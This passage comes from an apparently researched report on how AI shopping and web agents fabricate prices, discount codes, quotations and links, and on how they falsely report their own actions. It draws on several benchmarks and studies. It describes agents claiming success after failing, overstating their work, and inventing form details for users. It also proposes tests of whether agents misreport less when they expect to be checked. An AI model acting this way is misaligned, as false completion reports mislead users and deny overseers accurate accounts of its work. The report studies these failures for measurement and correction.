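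About 137 price answers, or 15%, were wrong, with a median error of $300. Cawley quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". The errors therefore look more like mix-ups, such as giving the price of a king-size mattress for a twin or of a laptop with twice the storage, than rough guesses at half-remembered prices, which would be expected to produce many near misses. In BeSeenByAI's hand check, 17 of 38 conflicts involved different plans or billing periods, which also suggests mix-ups. But an assistant that recalls a launch price after a deep price cut would also be off by hundreds of dollars, and only a record of what each assistant read could distinguish the two causes.

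Product.ai's results also varied widely between services. The rate of what it calls costly errors was 56% for the free version of Gemini and 54% for the paid one. Claude's rate was 44% for the free version and 21% for the paid one, and the paid versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity had rates of 17% and 14%. These rates include errors other than wrong prices, and the coverage does not define a costly error, so the ranking of the services is more informative than the rates themselves.

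Free Gemini also gave inconsistent answers to the same question 29% of the time. This could be a sign of guessing, since an assistant that reads the same page five times should report the same price each time. But the answers could also differ because a new search brought up a different page.

### How an invented discount code comes about

A shop normally displays its prices, but the list of codes it will accept sits in its own checkout system. A model can therefore produce a code that looks right in every respect and does not exist. For the running shoes at Tarnside, it could happen like this:

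1. The model puts together a likely code from memory. Many codes consist of a word and a round number, sometimes with another word or a year attached. SimplyCodes, the coupon company, gives SAVE20NOW, HOLIDAY25OFF and FREESHIP2024 as typical inventions.
2. The code suggests an offer. RUN20 sounds like 20% off running gear, so the answer promises 20% off. That is a second unsupported claim, since a real RUN20 might take £20 off orders above £150.
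3. The answer adds a reassurance. In SimplyCodes' illustration, an assistant recommends SAVE20 for a pair of Nike shoes and says that it "was verified recently". This is a claim about a check, and it needs its own support.
4. The shopper enters the code. The checkout looks for exactly that string among the shop's codes. If it finds a match, it goes on to the expiry date, the contents of the basket and whether this customer qualifies.

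By the time of that check, the user already has the answer, unless the agent tried the code itself.

Asking for another code after a rejection improves a shopper's chances only slightly. If 25 common words and four common numbers make 100 plausible codes, and Tarnside accepts two of them, one random guess has a 2% chance of working, and three different guesses give about a 6% chance that at least one works. In SimplyCodes' illustration, the assistant apologises for SAVE20 and offers NIKE25, which the checkout describes as expired. The shopper then tries WELCOME, which also fails. If NIKE25 has expired, the shop must once have issued it. A model that produced such a code from memory would have recalled something real, but its claim that the code works now would still be a fabrication.

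An agent is more likely to give a working code if it searches for one instead of inventing it, but the code will still often fail. SimplyCodes cites a study by Dealspotr in which 35.6% of the codes on coupon sites worked. According to SimplyCodes, these sites earn a commission when a visitor clicks through to the shop, whether or not the code is valid, so they have little reason to remove codes that don't work. SimplyCodes competes with these sites by offering codes it has checked, so it has an interest in making them look bad. If the figure is roughly right, an agent that correctly copies a code from a coupon site will still give the user one that doesn't work nearly two times out of three.

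SimplyCodes blames the inventions partly on tokenization, the way a language model splits text into chunks before processing it. The model may split SAVE20NOW in an odd place, and SimplyCodes argues that this prevents it from checking the code exactly. Tokenization could well make a model miscopy a code, but it doesn't explain why a model offers one that no page showed. Even a model that handled every character perfectly would not know which codes Tarnside accepts.

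SimplyCodes also publishes a hallucination rate for promo codes. The data attached to its article put the rate at 28.6% to 91.4%, depending on the model, as of December 2025. Both figures come from a 2024 study of systematic reviews (structured surveys of research literature), in which 28.6% was the result for GPT-4 and 91.4% the result for Google's Bard. That study did not test discount codes, so the range does not measure how often assistants invent them.

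Other available evidence doesn't show how often AI tools invent discount codes. Perplexity gave Which? a correct Tefal code, but that is a single case. The 37% in the test Manic described refers to fake deals accepted, not codes invented. SimplyCodes repeats a software company's warning that store chatbots make up codes, but the warning doesn't include a rate.

A useful test would ask an agent for discount codes at a fixed set of shops, save each trajectory, and enter every suggested code at checkout within the hour. It would report codes copied from a page separately from codes that appeared on no page the agent saw. Shoppers could then learn how often the suggested codes work, and developers how often the agent makes one up.

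### When the agent already has the coupons

Li, Mao and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com (August 2026) removed much of this uncertainty by giving the agent its coupons and calculating the correct bill themselves. In *ComboShoppingBench*, they tested 11 models on 291 shopping tasks. They ran each model with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 22 configurations. A task might ask for a phone with accessories that fit it, or a meal for five, within a budget. The agent searches a frozen copy of a catalogue with more than 4.3 million products, plus takeaway and local shops, and has a calculator. It must recommend a basket, pick from five or six coupons and report the cost.

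The coupons are made up for each task, but they follow the sort of rules that real ones do. Some need a minimum spend, some cover only one category, and some exclude each other. The final payment for a basket B with a set of coupons C is

P(B, C) = S(B) − Σ D_c + F(B),

where S(B) is the price of the goods, D_c is the discount from each coupon c in the set, and F(B) is the delivery fee. Fixed reductions come off first. A percentage coupon then takes D_c = min(S̃_c(1 − r_c), K_c), where S̃_c is what remains of the price of the goods it covers, r_c is the fraction the customer still pays, and K_c is the largest discount allowed.

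Li and colleagues work through an example with 150 yuan of goods. One coupon takes 20 yuan off orders of at least 120, and another takes 10% off, up to 20 yuan. The first brings the price to 130 and the second to 117, and a 5-yuan delivery fee makes the total 122. An agent that applied the 10% coupon first would get 135, then 115, and report the wrong total of 120 even though all its inputs were correct.

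GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning did best, passing 61.2% of the tasks. To pass, an answer had to satisfy the request, use the best legal combination of coupons, stay within budget, give a clear explanation and report amounts correctly. The 61.2% therefore doesn't measure how often prices were correct, and neither does Product.ai's 86%. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning scored highest on reporting amounts, at 94.8%, but passed only 11.3% of the tasks, mainly because its answers failed the presentation standards.

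The table gives the results for seven configurations, as percentages of the 291 tasks.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Coupon IDs valid | Coupons legal for the basket | Amounts complete and correct | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | On | 99.3 | 96.6 | 90.4 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 94.8 | 88.3 | 70.8 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 99.7 | 98.3 | 94.8 | 11.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Off | 83.5 | 78.4 | 57.0 | 14.1 |
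| Qwen3.6-27B | On | 95.9 | 87.3 | 61.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Off | 98.3 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 12.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | Off | 88.7 | 66.7 | 45.0 | 3.1 |

The column on amounts is the closest measure of whether agents report prices and discounts truthfully. A program recalculates the bill for the basket and coupons that the agent named, and a language model compares the result with the agent's answer, allowing a difference of 0.05 yuan. The answer must correctly state the price of every item, the subtotal before discounts, the discount from each coupon, and the final payment including delivery. Across the 22 configurations, between 45.0% and 94.8% of answers were correct on all four, so the best configuration failed in about 15 of the 291 tasks and the worst in about 160.

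Those failures include answers that give the right total but omit one item's price, as well as answers with a false total. Li and colleagues publish a single score for all four requirements, so the share of answers that misstated a discount or a total is unknown. It can't exceed 5.2% for the best configuration or 55% for the worst.

The model that compared the amounts seems reliable at this narrow task. Li and colleagues checked it against human judgments on 30 answers, and its decisions matched theirs in 113 of 114 cases. The reported agreement and error rates imply that the sample contained only six real failures, and that the model detected all six and raised one false alarm. All 30 answers came from one configuration of Qwen, so the check provides little evidence of its accuracy on answers from the other models.

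Many of the wrong amounts are probably arithmetic slips, because the agent had the prices and the coupon rules in front of it. For example, Qwen3.6-27B's score for amounts fell from 81.1% to 61.5% with extended reasoning on, whereas most of the other models improved. It also made more calculation errors and used the calculator less, with average calls per task falling from 4.21 to 1.19. Li and colleagues suspect that the model relied on its own reasoning for sums that needed exact computation. A developer could fix that by making the agent use the calculator for every total.

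A few failures may be fabrications in the strict sense. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro with extended reasoning averaged 2.36 tool calls per task and made none in at least one task. An agent that has not searched the catalogue has seen no products or prices, so any price in its answer would be a fabrication. Li and colleagues had instructed every agent not to invent prices, discounts or delivery fees.

The coupon ID scores are the most relevant to invented codes. Two configurations of Claude Opus with extended reasoning named only valid IDs in all 291 tasks, while Kimi K2.6 without it failed to do so in about 48. Some of those 48 may be incomplete answers rather than made-up coupons. For some models, a more common mistake was choosing a coupon that exists but can't be applied. Doubao without extended reasoning, for example, named valid IDs in 88.7% of tasks but a legal combination in only 66.7%. These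 agents chose from a short list of labels such as C1 and C2, with the rules for each. An agent looking for a code at Tarnside has no such list, so even a perfect score here would not show that it would avoid making one up.

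## Invented article content and links

A shop's checkout rejects an invented discount code within seconds, but a user can discover an invented sentence from an article only by opening the page and reading it. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

Suppose a user asks an agent what a running magazine's review says about the £100 shoes. The agent could misreport the review in several ways:

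- A paywall blocks the review, and the agent summarises it anyway, using the headline and what such reviews usually contain.
- The agent reads the review and adds a detail that isn't in it, such as the weight of the shoes.
- The reviewer ran 500 miles in the shoes, and the agent reports 300.
- The agent puts a sentence in quotation marks that the reviewer never wrote.
- The agent builds a link from the magazine's address and the name of the shoes, and no page exists there.

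The wrong mileage is a contradiction. The other errors are fabrications, unless the agent took the material from some other page.

In *AlphaEval* (2026), a study of how agents perform in production, models that could not retrieve current information substituted outdated facts from training and gave no hint of uncertainty. This accounted for about 30% of failures in an analysis of roughly 130 evaluation results. Models also misreported papers they had found. GLM-5 reversed the main finding of a paper that compared two training methods, crediting each with the other's strength.

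### A wrong percentage and a wrong date

An altered report may contain little that looks wrong. One agent was asked to investigate an image-captioning model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and report its main uses and notable performance comparisons. The agent reached the abstract of the research paper behind the model, which gives a 2.8% gain on CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches captions written by people. The agent reported the gain as 6.2%.

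The agent found the right paper and gave the right measure and direction of change, but it stated more than twice the gain reported in the paper. Someone who checked only that it had opened a suitable source would have accepted the answer. Rosset and colleagues think even humans are likely to miss this error.

The second case comes from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at JPMorganChase had four "deep research" agents write reports on large American companies in the style of a stock analyst. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, had accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024. It cited the CMA's own page on the case, where the timetable gives 3 November for both events. The report was correct about the regulator, the company and the outcome.

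Haque and colleagues call this a hallucination. It is either a contradiction or a fabrication, depending on whether the agent opened the page, and comparing the finished report with its source cannot show whether it did.

They also measured how often cited pages supported the agents' claims. The table gives average results for reports that followed the format of one of two professional research firms. The underlying models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, date from 2025.

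| Agent | Claims per report | Supported by the cited page (%) | Not supported (%) | Impossible to check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23.4 | 86.0 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Perplexity | 24.7 | 75.6 | 18.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemini | 27.4 | 69.6 | 17.3 | 13.1 |
| Grok | 19.1 | 53.2 | 34.1 | 12.7 |

At these rates, a typical OpenAI report would contain two or three unsupported claims and a typical Grok report six or seven. All four agents did worse on numerical claims than on descriptive ones. Perplexity's sources, for instance, supported 88.7% of its descriptive claims but 73.7% of its numerical ones. The "not supported" column includes true claims that the cited page doesn't contain, so it is not an error rate.

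### What Mind2Web 2 counted as a hallucination

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, provides an earlier baseline with 130 long research tasks on the live web. In a sample of 30 tasks, people opened an average of 110 web pages per task. On those 30 tasks, annotators labelled errors by hand in one answer from each of five systems, collected between April and June 2025.

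The hallucination rate is the share of tasks in which the answer has invalid attribution or is unsupported. Attribution is invalid when a link has expired, is malformed or was made up. An answer is unsupported when the link works but the page does not back the claim, either because the agent misreported the page or because the page is irrelevant.

OpenAI Deep Research had a rate of 23%, or about 7 of the 30 tasks. The other four systems (ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro Search, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research and OpenAI's Operator) had rates of at least 50%. With so few tasks, a result of 7 in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 41%. The people who did the same tasks also made mistakes, such as placing the University of Waterloo in the United States, but they invented no links.

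This measure counts expired links and misread pages, even though the agent invented nothing in those cases. It also omits claims that have no link, such as a list of Nobel laureates' birthplaces that Operator gave without sources. Gou and colleagues think their rate probably understates hallucination because it omits such claims.

The 23% is also hard to compare with the 11.2% for OpenAI's agent in the finance study, because the 23% is a share of answers and the 11.2% is a share of claims. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has an independent 1.3% chance of being unsupported, about 23% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. At 11.2% per claim, more than 90% would. The agent therefore did much worse on the finance reports, although the percentage reported for them is lower. The reports may have been harder, since they contain many exact figures.

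### Wrong links to pages the agent had visited

Operator gave many invalid links even though it used a real browser. Gou and colleagues examined its trajectories and found that it often reached the right page and then reported the wrong address. In a task about fellowships, it opened the correct page but gave a link that differed from the real one by a few words.

They attribute this partly to the difficulty of writing an answer from a very long record, and note that Operator lacked a good way to store facts with their sources. Its reliance on screenshots probably made the problem worse, because it tended to miscopy random-looking strings, and one wrong character can break a web address. The researchers had also told Operator to give every item in a list its own link, so if it lost track of an address, it could either leave a gap or write one that looked right.

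In another run, Operator invented three links that followed the URL patterns of Federal Reserve speeches and Reuters articles, and the whole answer was a hallucination. Hugging Face's agent made up a link for buying a product on Amazon without opening Amazon. All of these links are equally useless to a user who clicks on them, but the trajectory does support what Operator wrote about the fellowship, whereas it had no basis for the supposed speeches.

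Live browsing helped with information that changes. Gou and colleagues identified 57 tasks that depended on relative dates or facts such as product prices, and most systems completed less of these tasks than of the others. Operator and the human participants did about as well or better on them, which suggests that the 57 tasks were not simply harder. Operator's average completion score across all tasks was still only 26%, against 54% for OpenAI Deep Research. Gou and colleagues report that agents without live browsing often gave outdated or invented information in such cases, but they labelled errors on too few tasks to give a separate hallucination rate for the 57.

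Newer results on the benchmark cover success but not hallucination. In May 2026, *QUEST* (2026) reported that an openly available research agent scored 30.7%, against 28.0% for OpenAI Deep Research. In the original paper, OpenAI's system also fully completed 28.0% of tasks. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because the researchers revised several tasks in October 2025, according to the changelog in OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2* (2025). The leaderboard described in OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2 Overview* covers completion, success, time and answer length, but not hallucination. The rates of 23% and at least 50% therefore describe products from spring 2025, before the release of ChatGPT agent.

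### Invented quotations and poor sourcing in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger study of search assistants, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

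The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. These problems included missing context and opinion presented as fact. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems.

The assistants differed greatly in sourcing but very little in accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Many of Gemini's sourcing problems came from missing evidence rather than demonstrably false content, since 42% of its answers linked to no specific page. It also tended to attribute claims to a broadcaster, with phrases such as "according to", without linking to that broadcaster. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began by asking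 the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible.

Neither figure gives the rate of invented details. In its press release, the EBU (2025) describes the 20% as including hallucinated details and outdated information. Several assistants, for example, named Francis as the current pope a month after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Some outdated claims came from real but old pages, such as a 2006 BBC article that Copilot used as evidence of a current vaccine trial. The sourcing figure may include some inventions. ChatGPT gave many numbers about China's exports that were in neither of its sources, and the Swiss journalist who checked them could hardly tell whether they were true.

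Direct quotations are easier to judge because their wording can be checked against the source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% (about 126, or just under 5% of all answers) had a significant problem with it. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

The 12% covers invented quotations, altered ones and real ones attributed to the wrong speaker. Perplexity made the first two errors in an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. It quoted a city council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find the statement anywhere. The union leader Sharon Graham had objected to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The meaning is close enough for a paraphrase, but Perplexity presented the altered wording as a direct quotation.

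Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced links to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a divisive topic might think NRK had quietly removed an article.

The answers that the BBC rated seem to have improved somewhat. The share with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of most of the assistants and the second used free versions, so the change of version is unlikely to explain the improvement.

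According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests that it had no newer ones. By then, 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a separate series of chatbot tests by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact.

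### When the link works but the page does not support the claim

A working link shows that the cited page exists, but this reveals little about the claim. Haque and colleagues give two more examples. One report correctly valued the chip-design software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion, but cited a press release that did not exist. The researchers found no trace of it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Another report correctly stated that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares, but linked to a real article about Amazon's results that did not give this number.

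A program that tested only whether links open would flag the true claim about Synopsys and pass the false date for the Amazon inquiry. To catch the wrong date, a checker has to compare the claim with the text of the page.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures wrong references and unsupported content separately. A reference is wrong if it does not exist or has incorrect details, and content is unsupported if the cited work does not back the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time.

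The table shows their results, published in February 2026, for questions about research papers. A single claim can have both faults.

| Model | Web search | Wrong reference (%) | Unsupported content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | Off | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | On | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0 | 29.5 |

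Web search removed most of the wrong references but a much smaller share of the unsupported content. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from a search result. A model could therefore find a paper's correct title and address without being able to read the details it reported. Claude's rate may be lower partly because it cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

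The rates for unsupported content may be somewhat too high. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the program that judged the claims received only about 1,500 words of selected text per claim, so it could miss support elsewhere in a long paper. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators about content 87.9% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An error of that size would not account for the difference between 6.4% and 51.6%.

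Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers in the same conversation, because the model's input includes its earlier answers. A user who sees the same source cited twice may take the repetition as confirmation, although the model may only have copied its own mistake.

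## False reports of what the agent did

Suppose the shopping agent writes, "I applied RUN20, and the total is now £80," when it never entered a code and the basket still comes to £100. Because this claim is about the agent's own actions, it can be checked only against the trajectory or the basket, not against a price list or an article.

The £80 figure is suspicious because it leaves out the £4.99 that Tarnside charges for delivery on orders under £90. An agent that reports £80 probably calculated it instead of reading it.

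### Was the action possible?

Rosset and colleagues use two codes for such claims. In an action contradiction, the agent could have performed the action, but the evidence shows that it did not. An example is "I applied RUN20" when the basket was open and the code box on the screen was empty. In an action fabrication, nothing shows that the action was possible, as when the agent makes the same claim after a CAPTCHA kept it out of the shop.

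A trajectory is more reliable for checking claims about the agent's actions than claims about the shop, because it lists every action the agent took but shows only some of the shop's pages. For example, if no step enters RUN20, the agent did not enter it.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. The agents operated these services by writing code instead of clicking on pages. The paper classifies false reports by what the agent claims. An action hallucination is a claim to have done something that does not appear in the record. A state hallucination is an invented condition, such as a file that does not exist. An outcome hallucination is a false claim of success despite evidence of failure.

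The table applies both schemes to the running shoes. Rosset and colleagues use "output" for claims about facts.

| What happened | What the agent reported | Rosset and colleagues | Pysklo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basket was open, but the agent never typed the code | "I applied RUN20" | Action contradiction | Action hallucination |
| A CAPTCHA kept the agent out of the shop | "I applied RUN20" | Action fabrication | Action hallucination |
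| The agent typed the code and the shop rejected it | "Your discount is in place" | Output contradiction | Outcome hallucination |
| The agent never opened the basket | "The total is now £80" | Output fabrication | State hallucination |

Whether an action was possible is not always obvious. Pysklo and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to create a "hub", a shared collection of files, in the storage service Box and add some test results to it. Box had opened this feature to outside programs only in July 2025, after most of the tested models were trained. The model, which had no instructions for Box, found the eight relevant files and tried to add them to a collection it had never created. Box returned empty values. The model then listed the existing collections, found only one, called "Favorites", and noted the mismatch. It did nothing further, but reported that it had created the hub, added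 eight files and verified the result.

All three claims were false, although the number of files was right. The model completed the same task when it had Box's instructions, so the action was possible. That makes the false report an action contradiction under Rosset and colleagues' codes. But in the failed run, the model had not found any way to create a hub, so the report would be an action fabrication if "possible" means "possible with what the agent had found".

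Neither study gives a separate rate for false reports of actions, and both count them together with invented facts. Rosset and colleagues' verifier found 0.40 to 0.50 hallucinations per run for an agent using GPT-5, and 0.82 to 1.08 for Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Pysklo and colleagues had another model label the runs, and it found hallucinations in 36.8% of them overall. The rate ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout.

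### When every report says "done"

In a 2026 experiment, a lone researcher compared what browser agents reported with the state of the page when they stopped. The researcher fixed a test for success before each run and did not show it to the agent. For a login task, for instance, the page had to show a "Logout" link. Two openly available models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempted each of four tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in total.

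The table shows how many runs failed while the agent reported success.

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a target number of page elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one remains | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

No agent reported failure in any of the 160 runs. In 91 runs, the agent failed but reported success. In another five, all on the deletion task, Mistral Small ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion. The other 64 runs succeeded, so 41% of the 155 reports of success were true.

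These reports carried no information about whether a particular run had worked. Let D mean that the agent did the task and R that it reported success. Then

P(D | R) = P(R | D) × P(D) / P(R).

Among the runs that ended in a report, P(R | D) and P(R) were both 1, so P(D | R) = P(D), and reading the report would not have helped anyone estimate whether it was true. Knowing the task would have helped, since all 40 reports were true for logging in but only one in 40 was true for the changing controls.

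Mistral Small did report failure in 18 of 20 runs in which the researcher ended the session halfway through the task by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page. In those 18 runs, the model reported that the login page had returned. The researcher concluded that the agents were honest about conspicuous failures and never about subtle ones. The results fit that conclusion, but the conspicuous failures came from a task that the model otherwise always completed, so the two kinds of failure differed in task as well as in visibility.

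An earlier part of the experiment shows that an agent can make a false report even when it has the current page to check. Llama 3.3 70B logged in and correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, but then clicked the link, which logged it out. It then cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as evidence that it was logged in. This happened in 34 of 89 runs. When the researcher added three decoy links, which moved "Logout" from first to fourth place on the page, it happened in none of 26 runs.

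The experiment is too small to give general rates. One person designed, ran and checked it, and nobody else has repeated it. Twenty runs can distinguish 2 failures from 12, but not 12 from 14. Llama's failure rate varied from 10% to 60% between sessions, and the company serving that model has since withdrawn it. None of the tasks involved shopping, and both models are well behind the strongest available in late 2026.

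Tests of stronger models also found many false reports of success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on tasks that the researchers had deliberately altered. Four of the six text-based agents declared the task complete in 99–100% of runs, and 54–85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but were still wrong in 55% and 58% of those, so an agent that declares success less often is not necessarily more reliable when it does. The alterations made the tasks harder, so agents should make fewer errors on ordinary tasks.

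*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of agent failures, counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its actions and 52 in which it misreported a source. The true ratio may be smaller than 13 to 1, because a step that never happened tends to cause trouble later, whereas a user may never check a false citation.

Many false reports exaggerate real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. In some, the agent took an intermediate result as proof that the whole program worked. A shopping agent would make the same error if it entered the discount code RUN20, pressed "Apply" and announced a discount before seeing the shop's response.

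### Details the user never supplied

An agent can also make false claims to a website on the user's behalf. *GapLeak* (2026) uses "information gap" for a form that requests something the user has not provided. A person can skip the field or abandon the form, but an agent may invent a value or find the real one somewhere private, such as an open mailbox. Using the real value may disclose something the user wanted to withhold, although it is not a fabrication.

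Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, tested agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, with tasks such as taking out a subscription. The agents freely invented minor personal details, such as names in form fields, but not card numbers, security codes or addresses. The researchers do not say how often the agents invented names.

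The result for card numbers is weaker than it sounds, because the agents had little reason to make one up. In early trials, the models regularly refused to continue without payment details, so the researchers added a fictitious card number, expiry date and security code to the relevant prompts. The early refusals are better evidence that these models treated payment details differently from names.

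In an earlier hotel-booking study, *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) used requests such as "Book me a nice holiday with my husband", which left out names and length of stay, details an agent may have to fill in. GPT-4o completed 84 of 100 reservations on a mock booking site. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose an average of 5.2 nights for married couples and 3.6 for unmarried ones. A default length of stay may be sensible as a suggestion, but the hotel receives it as the customer's choice once the agent submits it.

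Most forms accept any plausible entry, unlike the discount code box at a checkout. If an agent enters an invented name, the user may not find out until the name fails to match a passport or bank card.

Rosset and colleagues classify invented user information as action fabrication. The label fits poorly because the agent does fill in the field, but with made-up content. A count of action fabrications may therefore combine false names, which mislead the website, with false reports of actions, which mislead the user.

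An agent that lacks information can ask the user for it instead of inventing it. *Fara-1.5* (2026) shows a newer agent completing a feedback form with a required question about how someone could improve. The agent entered the ratings it had, asked the user for the missing comment, copied the reply word for word and submitted the form. This was a single run with a simulated user, so it shows that an agent can do this but not how often it does.

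### Lie or mistake?

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. The agent's claim that the code RUN20 had gone through would be a lie only if the model internally represented the code as having failed when it wrote the claim. If the model wrongly represented the code as applied to the basket, the claim would be an honest mistake. The model might also write "done" at the end of its runs by default, without assessing the basket.

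A false report alone is consistent with all of these explanations. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and act in physical or simulated spaces, found false reports of success even when the agent had made no progress. The researchers could not tell from behaviour whether the models had misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop. Some models also made the opposite error. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but did not report success in 201 of them, which looks more like poor judgement than an attempt to appear successful.

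Other cases are easier to explain as mistakes. In the tests with altered tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted an Amazon return, received a fake success message planted by the researchers, and stopped without checking the order's status. In one of Pysklo and colleagues' runs, gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar, skipped that step and later reported that everything was complete. Claude Haiku's report about the hub is harder to explain this way, because the model had just noted that the collection it needed was missing.

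Written reasoning like Haiku's is useful evidence when it contradicts the agent's report, but reasoning that matches the report cannot rule out deliberate misreporting. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning can omit what drove an answer. A developer could also give the same model the finished trajectory in a new session and ask whether the agent had applied the code. A correct answer would show that the model can read the trajectory, which makes inability a less likely explanation for the false report.

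Another test would change only whether the agent expects someone to check its work. After the agent's last action, the developer could tell it in half the runs that a person will inspect the basket, then ask for a report in every run. If false reports were rarer in the runs with the warning, the agent would be responding to the chance of being caught. The warning should come after the last action because an earlier one might make the agent work more carefully.

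Agents make false reports even when nobody gives them a reason to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* studied agents that were under no pressure or instruction to lie. Other researchers have seen agents conceal broken tools and report success. According to the same paper, Anthropic scores its models on "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

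The user who expected to pay £80 is missing the discount whether or not the agent lied, and in either case the remedy is to check the basket. A lying agent could be more dangerous, because it might concentrate its false claims where users are least likely to check. That gives developers a good reason to run these tests, but a user cannot tell from a single report whether the agent lied.

How soon the user discovers the error matters more to them. A missing discount is visible at payment if the user sees the total before confirming, as with OpenAI's wallet for agents. If the agent falsely reports that it has cancelled a free trial, the user may not find out until the first bill.

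## Why agents fill a gap instead of reporting it

An agent that never saw the final price of the running shoes could say so in one sentence. The best available explanation of why it sometimes reports £85 instead is an argument with three premises:

1. The fact is missing from what the agent has read when it writes its answer.
2. The language model can produce a plausible value anyway.
3. Training has made answering pay better than abstention, which means saying that the information was not found.

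If all three premises hold, we should expect the agent to invent a price. Each premise suggests a different remedy, so it matters how well the evidence supports each one.

### Facts the agent never read

Agents sometimes lack a fact because the website doesn't show it to them. BeSeenByAI's audit found that many pricing pages give automated readers no price. A script may load the price too late, or a CAPTCHA or block may keep the agent from reading the page. When blocked, the simulated agent in Siteline's study often took a price from a third-party blog instead of inventing one.

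Other facts are missing because the agent read the page too early. In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that operate apps from screenshots acted while a news feed or product list was still loading. An agent that reads Tarnside's page half a second before the price appears can't see the price, just like an agent blocked by a CAPTCHA, but it only needed to wait.

A page's text can also leave out what its layout shows. In *See and Remember*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a web agent that switches to screenshots when a page's text looks too sparse or too cluttered. They tested it on 680 questions about live websites, and screenshots alone raised its average score from 0.50 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

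In long runs, the model may also no longer receive the early pages. Han's agent, for example, got only its five most recent screenshots. Wang and colleagues gave their agent a running list of the addresses it had visited so that it could go back to them. This alone raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.59, and it helped most on easy questions that needed two pages, raising the score from 0.50 to 0.66. The list holds addresses rather than facts, so the result is better evidence that agents have trouble navigating than that they forget prices.

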